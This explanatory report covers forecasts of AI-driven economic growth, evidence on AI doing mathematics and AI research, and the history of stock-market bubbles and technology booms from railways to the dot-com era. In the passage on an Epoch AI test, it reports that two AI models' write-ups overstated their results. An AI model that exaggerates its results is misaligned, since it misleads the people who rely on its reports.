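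His second objection is that the model has a single stock of ideas, so better AI speeds up research only by making the whole economy richer, which increases spending on research of every kind. If AI systems can improve AI directly, the feedback loop is much shorter. AI might also help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the past trend of ideas getting harder to find.

Coey also suggested adding digital workers as a separate input that companies can accumulate. Machines in the model already do whole tasks without people, and companies can already buy more of them, so digital workers would make a difference only if they could do the tasks that other machines can't.

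Coey admitted that suggesting extensions is far easier than building a model that includes them. One existing model, *GATE* (2025), does include research on AI chips and software, and it makes rapid construction of data centres costly. Users choose many of its assumptions, so it is better suited to comparing possible futures than to predicting which one will happen.

Peter McCluskey, who heard Jones speak, disagrees with him about timing. On his blog Bayesian Investor, he forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some jobs for decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth requires, because he thinks general-purpose robots will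 arrive around then.

He argues that AI changed about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned from one task to another. The data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of the effect. He also thinks the dispute over σ stops mattering once robots can do human work. Energy and materials might still limit growth, but the supply of people would not.

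McCluskey is right that a model fitted to past automation can't detect a change that has barely begun. His own date depends on robots improving as quickly as language models have, and he didn't run the model with his assumptions to check that it produces 30%. Jones points out that more than twenty years have passed since self-driving cars succeeded in a race organised by DARPA, an American defence research agency. He also cites radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, partly because they do more than read scans.

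### Can AI do research?

The shorter loop that Coey describes requires AI to produce new ideas, and the clearest evidence that it can comes from mathematics. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that month, along with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture concerns problems that computers can't solve quickly even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof invents a completely new construction. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

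These results show that AI can solve problems that the best human researchers had failed to solve for decades. But mathematics has unusually few weak links, because the question is already precise, nobody has to build a laboratory, and a computer program can check a formal proof line by line. A new battery or drug requires months of physical tests. Jones also argues that people still have to decide which hypotheses to test.

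Research on AI itself is somewhere in between, since most experiments run on computers but someone has to choose them and interpret the results. Clark (2026) argued in *Automating AI Research* that AI had already automated a major part of this work, mainly the engineering. Claude Mythos Preview, one of his company's models, solved 93.9% of the problems in SWE-Bench, a standard test of programming ability. Most of the people he met at leading AI companies wrote their code entirely through AI.

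AI systems have since taken on longer pieces of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that one OpenAI model carried out the later stages of another's training from fairly vague instructions. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made fewer than a tenth of the decisions about direction. It also said that no AI system could yet design its own successor without human help.

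Epoch AI tested the more inventive part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two AI models to devise a training method as good as a recent human invention they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent.

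A single task can't measure general research ability, and AI models are improving quickly. Still, the results fit a weak-link account of research. AI has made coding and running experiments much faster, but the need to find a good idea and judge honestly whether it worked has so far limited the gain. If AI learns to do those steps well too, research on AI could speed up sharply. Growth in the wider economy would speed up only as AI took over other kinds of work, or if the returns to research were much higher than the 0.32 estimated from past American growth.

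### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Ezra Karger and others, separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about economics. Its median forecast for US growth to 2030, described earlier, was 2.5% a year. The researchers also asked all four groups what growth would be under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI.

The rapid scenario comes close to the first premise of the argument for explosive growth. In this scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching people's current cost and reliability, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, compared with 47% for moderate progress and 39% for slow progress.

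| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2045–2049, with no scenario specified | 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Accurate forecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% by 2050, about the American average for 1992–2001, and gave a 10% chance to growth above 7%. In the fast simulation by Jones and Tonetti, two of the best-known sceptics of a sudden explosion in growth, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040.

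The researchers then divided up the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% of it was uncertainty within each economist's own forecasts. Disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given speed of AI progress accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how fast AI would progress accounted for only 0.3%. Cunningham had instead concluded that the dispute was mainly about how capable AI would become.

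The broad scenarios may exaggerate this contrast. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress may picture very different machines, and the method counts the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The survey may also have missed people with the most extreme expectations of AI. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 90 economists and 57 AI specialists finished it, and only two of the economists in the final sample came from its list of the most prominent. The researchers also suspect that showing respondents charts of past growth may have pulled their forecasts towards past rates.

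In written explanations of their cautious forecasts, the economists most often mentioned the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars, or shortages of energy and chips. According to the researchers' summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, several doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. These explanations, like the long-run forecasts that Davidson cited, rely heavily on the historical record. Delays and shortages could still hold growth down in the rapid scenario, but the precedents come from economies in which people had to do most of the work that machines could not.

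## What a bubble is, and how often booms end in crashes

Published estimates of how often booms end in crashes range from about 10% to 80%, mostly because researchers define "boom" and "crash" differently. Past booms therefore provide no single base rate for testing the claim that the AI boom will escape a bust.

### Three meanings of "bubble"

Many economists call something a bubble if its price is far above its fundamental value, which is what the asset's future payments to its owner are worth today. Applying this definition takes a model of those payments. In the simplest one, a share that will pay a dividend D next year, growing at a rate g for ever, is worth

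D / (r − g)

where r is the yearly return that investors require. With a dividend of $5 and a required return of 8%, the share is worth $100 if dividends grow by 3% a year, $167 if they grow by 5% and $250 if they grow by 6%. An investor who pays $167 may be overpaying by two-thirds or may be right about growth, and nobody can tell which from the price. A researcher who finds a bubble this way may simply have assumed the wrong growth rate, and for a new technology there is little history from which to estimate the right one. Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, add that the model would also have to describe how investors with different beliefs affect one another. They prefer to do without it.

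Eugene Fama, a Chicago economist who shared the Nobel prize for research on asset prices, doubts that bubbles exist. In his Nobel lecture he defined one as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". If investors could predict a large fall, they would sell at once, and the price would never get so high. To prove Fama wrong, a researcher has to write down a rule for spotting bubbles, apply it to every case that fits, and show that prices then tend to fall. In 2016 Fama said that nobody had done this. His definition doesn't require an estimate of fundamental value, but it excludes an overpriced share that drifts back to a sensible level over ten years.

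Goetzmann and his co-authors define a bubble by prices alone, as a boom followed by a crash that wipes out the gain. A market that doubles in three years and then halves is one example. Anyone with a long price record can choose thresholds and count such cases, but nobody can identify a bubble in this sense until it is over. The definition also doesn't require investors to have been foolish, since they may have had good reasons for their hopes and then received bad news.

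People who say that AI is in a bubble may mean that shares cost more than they are worth, which is a judgement about today's prices. They may instead mean that prices will fall back to where they started. That is a forecast, and how often past booms reversed is relevant evidence.

### Forty industry booms

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) took up Fama's challenge by dividing American shares into 48 industries and searching the years from 1928 to 2012 for large run-ups. To qualify, an industry's shares had to return at least 100% over two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They also had to be up by at least 50% over five years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. The researchers recorded the first month in which an industry passed the test, then ignored that industry for two years to avoid counting the same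 boom more than once.

The study found 40 run-ups and defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more from any point in the following two years, roughly the size of the fall in chip makers' shares in the second half of 2026. By that standard, 21 of the 40 industries crashed. In an ordinary two-year period, an industry's chance of a crash was 14%.

The result depends a good deal on the size of the run-up. In this table, a "further boom" means that the return over the next two years exceeds the return on safe government debt by at least 40 percentage points.

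| Two-year gain, both in total and relative to the market | Number of run-ups | Crashed within two years | Boomed further | Average return over the next two years, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | +3% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | +1% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | −14% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | −10% |

A crash was only slightly more likely than usual after a market-beating gain of 50%, but it was the normal outcome after a gain of 150%. Industries with volatile share prices crash more often anyway, but Greenwood and colleagues found that a large run-up made a crash more likely even among industries of similar volatility.

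They repeated the exercise for other countries and found 107 run-ups between 1987 and 2012, of which 53, also about half, crashed. But shares in these countries crashed in 24% of all two-year periods, more often than in the United States. A run-up therefore roughly doubled the chance of a crash there, while it nearly quadrupled the chance in the United States.

These percentages come from few cases. The 80% is 12 of 15 industries, and the cases overlap in time. Four of the 21 American crashes followed run-ups in 1928 and 1929, and five followed run-ups in 1999 and 2000. Grouping the crashes whose run-ups came within about a year of each other leaves only eight separate episodes. Greenwood and his co-authors allowed for this clustering in their statistical tests and still advise taking the evidence "with a grain of salt".

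### Likely crashes and ordinary returns

Fama was right about one thing. An investor who bought all 40 industries just after their run-ups would have earned 0% on average over the next two years, the same as the market. The industries that crashed lost 42% over those two years and the others gained 46%, and the two groups nearly cancel out:

(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) / 40 ≈ 0%

Someone who sold after every run-up would have avoided the crashes but missed gains about as large as the crash losses. The price rise alone therefore predicted crashes well but did not predict the average return.

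A crash also doesn't necessarily mean a loss for investors who bought when the run-up was first visible, because prices can keep rising for months before they fall. On average, the 21 industries that crashed peaked six months after that point, at prices 30% higher. Computer hardware shares met the test for a run-up in March 1999, more than doubled over the next 17 months and then lost 68% of their value. Precious metals shares met it in December 1979, rose another 108% in nine months and then fell 48%. They count as a crash, even though two years after meeting the test they were still 9% above their price at that point.

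Investors who bet against a boom can be ruined even if they are right. *Nobody warns you before a bubble bursts*, by the financial writer Robin Powell, gives the example of Julian Robertson, a well-known fund manager who called the technology boom of the late 1990s a Ponzi scheme and stayed out of it. His clients withdrew billions of dollars, and he closed his fund in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked.

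The average return after these run-ups was ordinary only compared with the market's, and the market also did badly. American industries normally earned 21 percentage points more than safe government debt over two years, but after these run-ups they earned 10 points less. When the booming industry crashed, the whole market lost an average of 13% over the two years. Moving from the booming industry into other shares would have helped less than leaving the stock market, though nobody could have known in advance in which of the 40 cases to do so.

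### What the booms that crashed had in common

Investors can see more than the price. Greenwood and his co-authors compared the 21 run-ups that crashed with the 19 that did not on eleven further measures, most of which earlier writers on bubbles had suggested. Five differed clearly in the American data:

- **Acceleration.** More of the gain had come in the second year. The difference between the two-year and the first-year return was 123 percentage points in the industries that crashed and 91 in the others.
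- **Rising volatility.** Share prices had become more volatile over the past year compared with those of other industries. In the run-ups that did not crash, they had become slightly less so.
- **New shares.** In the past year, 34% of firms had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5%, against 22%.
- **Young firms in the lead.** Newer companies had risen faster than older ones. In the run-ups that did not crash, they had lagged behind.
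- **An expensive market.** American shares in general cost 25 times their average earnings over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation, against 19 times.

The industries that crashed also had higher share prices relative to the accounting value of their assets, though the evidence for this is weaker. Sales growth did not reliably distinguish the two groups. It averaged 29% in the industries that crashed and 23% in the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Sales grew fast in nearly all the run-ups, including those that ended badly, so the fast sales growth people often cite to defend a boom does not show that it will avoid a crash.

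With eleven measures and only 40 cases, one or two measures would probably look predictive by luck. Under the strictest correction for this, one to three remain significant in the American data, depending on the version of the test, and only acceleration is significant in every version. Under a looser correction, which accepts that about a tenth of the findings may be false, six remain significant. Most of the same measures also distinguished the crashes in other countries, although many of those crashes were part of the same worldwide booms.

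Greenwood and his co-authors conclude that investors can identify bubbles in Fama's sense, imperfectly but in advance. An investor could have used these features to beat the market over two years, but not over one, because prices usually peaked too late. The conclusion is reasonable but relies on hindsight, because some of the features became well known through research on the dot-com crash, which supplied several of the cases. The general pattern, that larger run-ups end in crashes more often, is better supported than any single warning sign.

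### The American market since 1792

A boom in one industry need not lift the whole stock market. Goetzmann and his co-authors studied the whole market, using an index of 100 large American companies that starts in 1792 and excludes dividends. For each month, they measured how far the index had risen over the previous three years. If the rise was large enough, they checked whether an equally large rise or a full reversal followed.

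| Rise over three years | Months in which the index had risen this much | Another rise as large within five years | Full reversal within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 | 144 | 50 |
| 75% | 158 | 30 | 29 |
| 100% | 65 | 7 | 10 |

After a rise of 50%, another 50% rise was nearly three times as common as a full reversal. Neither happened in more than half of the cases (at least 200 of 394). Within the first year, however, reversals outnumbered further booms by 23 to 14.

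Goetzmann and colleagues say that booms were more likely to lead to further booms than to full reversals at every threshold and nearly every horizon. This fits the first row of the table well, but it barely fits the second and fits the last poorly. In the last row, even over five years, the longest period they report, there were 10 reversals and 7 further doublings after the market had doubled.

The last row is weak evidence either way, because the observations overlap. Suppose the index doubles over the three years to June and its three-year gain stays above 100% for the next nine months. The study counts this one boom ten times. If a crash then wipes out the gain, the study also counts ten reversals, although only one boom and one crash took place. Goetzmann and his co-authors warn that the 7 and the 10 may reflect one or two historical events, and that odds calculated from such numbers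 are "anecdote, not evidence". The 394 cases in the first row also represent far fewer than 394 separate booms.

The United States may also be an unusually favorable example. Its stock market began as a minor one and became the world's largest, surviving a civil war and two world wars. The Russian stock market did not survive the revolution of 1917, and a study of American prices leaves out its shareholders' losses. An earlier paper, *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015), avoids part of this problem by using data from stock markets around the world since the beginning of the twentieth century. Goetzmann found that a crash was only slightly more likely after a boom than at other times. About 10% of the markets that doubled in value later lost that gain.

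### Why the estimates differ

The 53% and 10% chances describe different events. One difference is that the first is for single industries and the second is for whole markets. A single industry's share prices move more than the whole market's, because across the market gains in some industries offset losses in others. The American index never doubled within twelve months in more than two centuries, whereas share prices in single industries have done so many times. A boom in one industry is also more likely to depend on a single hope, which one piece of bad news can destroy.

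The definition of a crash matters at least as much. Suppose an industry's shares double from 100 to 200, climb to 260 and then fall by 40% to 156. Greenwood and his co-authors would call this a crash. Under the definition in the long American study, it is not a reversal, because the price is still 56% above where the boom began. The price would have to fall by 62% from its peak to undo the whole gain.

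This example resembles what usually happened. The 21 industries that crashed had risen by 172% on average before they met the rule's criteria, and they lost 42% over the next two years. An investor who had owned them since before the run-up was therefore still about 58% ahead, counting dividends. It takes a 50% fall to undo a doubling, and only eight of the 40 industries (20%) were down by that much or more two years after detection. That share is much closer to Goetzmann's 10% than the headline figure of 53% is.

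The studies also differ in how long they wait for a crash. Greenwood and his co-authors allowed only two years, so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim to be right when prices fell in 2000. This limit misses slow declines. An industry that loses 20% a year for four years ends up down 59%, but after two years it has lost only 36% and doesn't count as a crash. The study of the American market waited up to five years. A longer wait can only add reversals, so the differences in unit and definition must explain why reversals were rarer in that study.

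The two groups agree on the average return after an industry boom. Goetzmann and his co-authors applied almost the same test to older American data, from 1871 to 1938, and extended the newer data to 2024. They found 52 booms in the older data and 48 in the newer, and in both sets prices were, on average, roughly flat afterwards. The older data are a real test of the finding because Greenwood and his co-authors had not used most of them.

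The two studies differ on whether a boom makes a further boom more likely. In industries whose shares had doubled within a year, Goetzmann and his co-authors found that large gains and large losses both became more common than usual. On this view, a boom is mainly a sign that an industry is volatile. Greenwood and his co-authors found that crashes became more common but further booms did not. Part of the difference may arise because they counted a fall of 40% at any time in the following two years as a crash, but required a high return over the whole two years for a further boom. Software shares rose by another 59% after March 1999 and then lost 60%, so they were recorded only as a crash.

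A forecaster therefore has to say which event they are predicting. Based on the record, an industry that has doubled and beaten the market by 100 percentage points has about a one in two chance of falling by 40% within two years. It is a good deal less likely to fall back to where it started. A whole national market is even less likely to do so, though the American figures come from very few separate booms.

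### Famous busts and forgotten booms

People who remember mainly the booms that crashed can greatly overestimate how often booms crash. Suppose that 20 of every 100 booms end in a crash, and that historians write about 18 of those 20 but only two of the other 80. Someone who reads all these histories will know of 20 booms, 18 of which crashed, and will conclude that 90% of booms end badly, when the true figure is 20%. The histories may all be accurate, but the reader is misled because historians wrote about most of the crashes and few of the other booms.

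The word "bubble" has the same bias, because hardly anyone uses it for a boom that lasted. Goetzmann describes bubbles as "booms that went bad".

Booms that don't end in crashes tend to be forgotten. American software shares passed Greenwood's test three times, in 1978, 1992 and 1999, but only the last run-up is famous. After the first they rose another 128% over two years, after the second they rose 42%, and after the third they fell 36%. Few people draw lessons about the stock market from the other run-ups that did not crash, which include drug companies in 1958, health care in 1978 and 1980, and aircraft makers four times between 1939 and 1976.

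Studying only the booms that crashed can also make harmless features look like warnings. Frantic trading, a familiar part of accounts of the dot-com boom, did not distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. Shares in the industries that crashed changed hands unusually often, but trading was at least as heavy in the run-ups that did not crash.

### What the experts expected

The same difficulty affects research on whether experts see crashes coming. *Fewer bubble warnings mean greater danger* (Powell, 2026) reports that Robin Greenwood, who also co-wrote the study of industries, and Christian Stolborg found 5,306 cases of boom and bust among individual American shares from 1980 to 2023. Each share had at least doubled in a year and was expensive, costing more than five times the company's sales or accounting value per share. It then fell by at least half within two years.

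When these shares peaked, analysts expected them to return an average of 52% over the next year, and only 7% of the forecasts were negative. They also expected the companies' long-term earnings to grow by more than 30% a year, about twice the market average. Analysts disagreed more than usual, but mainly about how good the future would be. Fewer than a tenth of newspaper articles about the companies used words such as "bubble" or "overvalued", and that proportion did not rise after the crash began.

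Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply, were also scarce. They had bet against only about 5% of the companies' shares, less than the market average. Some investors may have doubted the boom but not bet against it because borrowing these shares was expensive. Others may have had doubts and bought shares anyway. Powell cites a study by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, who found that hedge funds held large amounts of technology stock during the dot-com boom and sold many shares shortly before prices fell.

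The main limitation is that Stolborg and Greenwood chose these shares because they crashed. Analysts may have been just as hopeful about shares that doubled and kept rising, in which case their optimism would not have helped predict a crash. They are hopeful about most shares, and expected the average one to return 35%. Stolborg and Greenwood therefore ran a separate test that included run-ups without a crash. When analysts' forecasts of long-term growth were one standard deviation higher, the chance of a crash rose from 67% to 75%.

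That is better evidence for the conclusion in their abstract, reprinted in The Capital Spectator's *Research Review* (2025), that the most bullish forecasts predict the highest risk of a crash. But the effect is modest. Two-thirds of these shares crashed even when forecasts were no higher than usual for the group, so most of the danger came from the run-up and the high price. That rate is higher than the 53% for industries even though a crash here means a fall of 50%, which fits the pattern that smaller units are more volatile.

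### Whether talk of a bubble prevents one

Some investors find the widespread worry about AI shares comforting. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, said in November 2025 that it reassured her because the mood had been very different in the dot-com years. One of her colleagues added that it is hard for something to be a bubble if everyone is asking whether it is.

Owen Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, thinks past bubbles formed even though people were talking about them. In *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles*, he points to poems, songs and essays about the share manias of 1720, written while prices were still high. In 1929 the US Senate held a heated debate about speculation several months before the crash. Journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999, and Lamont, who was teaching finance then, remembers constant arguments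 about whether shares were overpriced. His rule of thumb is that people who have to ask whether they are in a bubble are probably in one or getting close. In early 2026, though, he thought the American market had not yet reached that point.

The investment strategist Joachim Klement draws the opposite conclusion in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon*. He relies on Stolborg and Greenwood's finding that the press rarely mentioned a bubble before a share collapsed. Yahoo was typical. The proportion of articles calling it a bubble rose about a year before its price peaked, but had halved by the time the price was falling. GameStop, a video-game retailer whose shares soared in 2021, was an exception, because journalists called it a bubble from the start.

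The two sets of facts are compatible. In the same year, a newspaper may run long articles about whether the whole market is in a bubble and report one company's results without mentioning a bubble. Lamont collected articles about the whole market, while Stolborg and Greenwood counted articles about individual companies.

Neither man's rule follows from his evidence, though. Lamont started from periods that ended in a crash and found that people had been worried. To show that worry signals a bubble, he would also need to look at periods when people worried and no crash followed, and he admits he has not done a rigorous analysis over time. The economist Robert Shiller warned about high American share prices in December 1996, and prices then doubled before they fell. Klement's argument has the same gap. Journalists seldom mentioned a bubble before shares crashed, but if they mentioned one just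 as seldom when other shares kept rising, their silence doesn't help predict a crash.

Lamont's examples are enough to refute the view that public worry prevents bubbles, because there was public worry in 1720, 1929 and 1999 and crashes still followed.

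## Railways, electricity and the internet: what happened to technology booms

The industry booms counted so far include those in precious metals and health care. The AI boom belongs to a narrower group, in which investors pay to build a new technology nationwide before anyone knows how much it will earn. Arguments about AI refer mainly to four earlier booms of this kind.

Most of the British figures are calculations by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, published in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) and *The Railway Mania* (2012). The figures for American railroads and for investment in the 1990s come from *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026), an article by Liaquat Ahamed, who also wrote *1873*, a history of that year's crash. The share prices for the 1920s and 1990s come from *Bubbles and Crashes*, by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch.

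| | British railways, 1840s | American railroads before 1873 | Electricity and radio, 1920s | Telecoms and internet, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peak investment** | About 7% of GDP | Nearly 5% of GDP | Part of a wider surge that included cars and housing | All information technology: nearly 5% of GDP, up from 3% |
| **Demand** | Investors implicitly expected revenue of £60 million a year and got £15 million | Many lines duplicated others or crossed thinly populated states | Nobody knew how broadcasting would make money | Too little traffic to pay for the new fibre-optic cables |
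| **Prices** | Share index fell 64% in four years | Investors dumped railroad bonds | Shares in RCA, a radio company, rose 13-fold, then fell 97% | Nasdaq index rose fivefold, then fell 77% |
| **What investors earned** | New lines took in £2.50 to £5 a year per £100 spent, before running costs | A third of bonds stopped paying interest | RCA took until the 1960s to regain its 1929 price | After inflation, the Nasdaq took until 2018 to regain its peak |
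| **Later use** | A network of 24,000 miles by the early 1920s | Cheaper freight and more productive farms | Power for factories for decades | Much of the fibre is still in use |

### The British Railway Mania

Britain had about 2,400 miles of railway in 1845. That year and the next, Parliament approved another 7,200 miles, though companies never built all of them. Railway spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, close to the national government's whole budget of £50 million. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* (2026) puts the peak at roughly 7% of GDP.

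Odlyzko worked out how much railway revenue investors must have expected. They imagined a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1850, and promoters promised annual revenue of £2,000 a mile. At that rate, 30,000 miles would bring in £60 million a year, ten times the industry's revenue in 1845 and more than a tenth of GDP. Actual revenue in 1852 was £15 million.

The new lines also cost more than promised. Promoters said a mile would cost about £20,000, so annual revenue of £2,000 a mile would equal 10% of the cost. Most new lines actually cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and took in £1,000 to £1,500 a year, or 2.5% to 5% of the cost. Coal and staff had to be paid for out of that revenue, at a time when safe government bonds paid about 3%.

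Many histories blame fraud, especially by George Hudson, the "Railway King", who stole from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud only hid the problem for a while. Profits plummeted even at well-run companies, because they too had built expensive branches with little traffic.

Historians disagree about whether railway investors in the 1840s should have known better. In the 1830s, "traffic takers" had forecast railway revenue quite accurately by counting the people and goods already using roads and canals. Odlyzko argues that anyone who studied their method and its record could have seen that the plans of the 1840s would fail. But Campbell, in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, found that investors correctly anticipated short-term changes in dividends and misjudged only the longer-term ones. Once short-term growth is taken into account, investors priced railways much like other companies for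 almost the whole episode. Campbell concludes that a bubble did not cause the rise and fall in railway share prices.

Campbell uses "bubble" to mean a price that investors' expectations can't justify. If a bubble is any boom that a crash reverses, the Mania was one, because railway shares ended 1849 at their lowest level of the decade. His result also doesn't show that the long-term expectations that ruined people were reasonable.

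The investors were nearly right about how large the industry would become. By 1905 British and Irish railways were taking in £109 million a year. But to an investor who wants a return of 5% a year, £100 due in 50 years is worth only about £9 today, so revenue that arrived half a century later than the investors expected did little to justify the prices they had paid.

### An earlier mania that paid

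Britain had an earlier railway mania in the 1830s, which Odlyzko describes in *This time is different* (2010). At its height, investors committed to spend more than 8% of a year's GDP. Share prices then crashed, and years of financial panics and depression followed.

Railway investors kept paying partly because they had to. A buyer of a £50 share might put down only £2 at first and owe the rest in instalments during construction. In January 1840, a large group of railways, excluding the three best lines, had cost shareholders £18.0 million and was worth £14.9 million on the stock market.

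Then the lines opened and made money. Average dividends on 52 established railways rose from 4.3% of invested capital in early 1843 to 7.3% in 1847. By the end of 1843, an investor in the London and South Western Railway who had paid every instalment would have put in £95.50 and owned shares worth £172.

This success was dangerous because people who remembered that the sceptics of the 1830s had been wrong were more willing to ignore sceptics in the 1840s.

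### American railroads and Jay Cooke

The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Companies paid for more than three-quarters of the construction by issuing bonds. A company can cut its dividend when traffic is poor, but it must pay interest on its bonds or default. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 railroad companies were paying dividends.

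Jay Cooke, the country's most prominent banker, had promised to raise $100 million for a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. By the start of 1873 he had raised only $14 million, and he began lending the railroad his depositors' money. His bank closed on 18 September, and the panic spread to other investors and lenders. New construction soon stopped.

Ahamed estimates that the crash set the railway network back by five years. Two more booms, in 1881 and 1893, also ended in busts. Edwards (2026) points out in *The year the bubble burst*, a review of Ahamed's book, that most of the railways built in that period still exist.

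The book calls the period after 1873 the first Great Depression, but its reviewers are less sure. Edwards notes that industrial production held up in Britain, France and Germany, though the United States had a long recession. Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn’t* (2026) describes the period as a boom with falling prices. James's *When Globalization Unravels* (2026) attributes the falling prices to cheaper transport, which made food cheaper for city dwellers but hurt farmers on both sides of the Atlantic. A new technology can therefore bring large overall gains and still leave some people outside the industry worse off.

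### Electricity, radio and the internet

In the early 1920s nobody knew how broadcasting would make money. Department stores ran radio stations to attract shoppers, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) broadcast programmes so that people would buy its radio sets. RCA's share price rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, then fell to $15 in 1932. By the time the price recovered in the 1960s, RCA earned most of its money from television, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch.

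Electricity companies had a more proven product, but many of their investors also lost heavily. Samuel Insull's group of utilities collapsed in 1932 and cost investors more than $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The power stations of that time lasted 40 to 50 years and kept supplying factories under new owners.

The online shop eToys shows how far expectations ran ahead of sales in the 1990s. Its revenue in 1999 was $30 million, about one day's revenue for the toy chain Toys "R" Us. In February 2000 investors valued eToys at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us. eToys shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and the company closed in March 2001.

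Telecoms companies made a similar mistake with cables. In 2000 an executive at WorldCom, one of the largest, forecast that internet traffic would grow at least a millionfold in five years, or about sixteenfold a year. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. Odlyzko estimates that companies wasted about $100 billion on long-distance fibre in the United States.

Investors' returns depended on when they bought. The Nasdaq was at 1,005 the day the browser company Netscape went public in August 1995. At its low in September 2002, the index was at 1,185, so someone who had bought that day in 1995 and held on was still up 18%, before dividends and inflation.

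### Why a useful technology can ruin its investors

Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, argues that a technology can transform an economy without making money for the companies that pioneer it. The main reason is competition. If a railway carries coal more cheaply than horses do, it can charge slightly less than the carters and keep the rest of the saving. But if a second railway opens, the two undercut each other, and most of the saving goes to people who burn coal.

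The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001, and everyone else got the other 96.3%, according to *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025). Suppose a technology is worth $100 billion to society and its owners keep $3.7 billion. They make a profit if they spent $2 billion developing it. If they spent $10 billion, they lose $6.3 billion, even though society as a whole is $90 billion better off. The 3.7% is an average, so the owners of any one technology may keep a larger or smaller share.

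Infrastructure makes the problem worse because companies have to build it in large pieces. Suppose a railway between two towns costs £1 million and earns £100,000 a year after running costs, a return of 10%. If a rival builds a second line for the same amount and the two split the traffic, each earns 5%. If they then cut fares to compete for passengers, each may earn almost nothing. Neither will close, because the track is useless elsewhere and any fare above the running cost is better than none. Shareholders kept paying for half-built lines in the late 1840s for much the same reason.

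Investors also don't know which companies will survive. Amazon survived, while the online grocer Webvan and the pet shop Pets.com failed. Web search seemed so unimportant that Yahoo paid other companies, including Google, to provide it. Sometimes one technology replaces another, as railways replaced canals.

A company can therefore have good reason to spend even when its industry is spending too much. Suppose ten companies each invest $10 billion to win a market that will be worth $80 billion to a single winner. Together they will lose $20 billion. But a company that believes it has a one-in-five chance of winning, when the real chance is one in ten, expects to win $16 billion on average for its $10 billion. Ahamed thinks this kind of reasoning has driven many booms.

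Kshirsagar adds that infrastructure owners could not base their prices on how much each customer gained. Railroads charged by weight and distance, so a farmer who used the railroad to sell a more valuable crop kept the extra profit. Kshirsagar also points to price regulation as a cause, but effective federal control of American railroads came nearly two decades after the 1887 law, too late to explain the losses of 1873.

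### Whether society needs the mania

Some people conclude that bubbles are good for society. They argue that cautious investors may never fund a good idea that competitors will copy, so railways get built only during a mania. On this view, investors' losses pay for infrastructure that everyone else goes on using.

The evidence is mixed on whether Britain's railway manias did more good than harm. William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, told Harford that the railway bubble left Britain with an inefficient network that still causes problems. Odlyzko (2016) agrees that the process was wasteful, but thinks central planning in the 1840s would probably have produced a worse result, because so few people understood what drove demand for railways. He also doubts that the social benefits of a third British mania, in the 1860s, outweighed investors' losses.

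A bubble can delay a technology. Shares in British electric lighting companies boomed and crashed in 1882. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe how Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, then passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light. London remained without electric lighting well into the 1890s, while Paris and New York had it.

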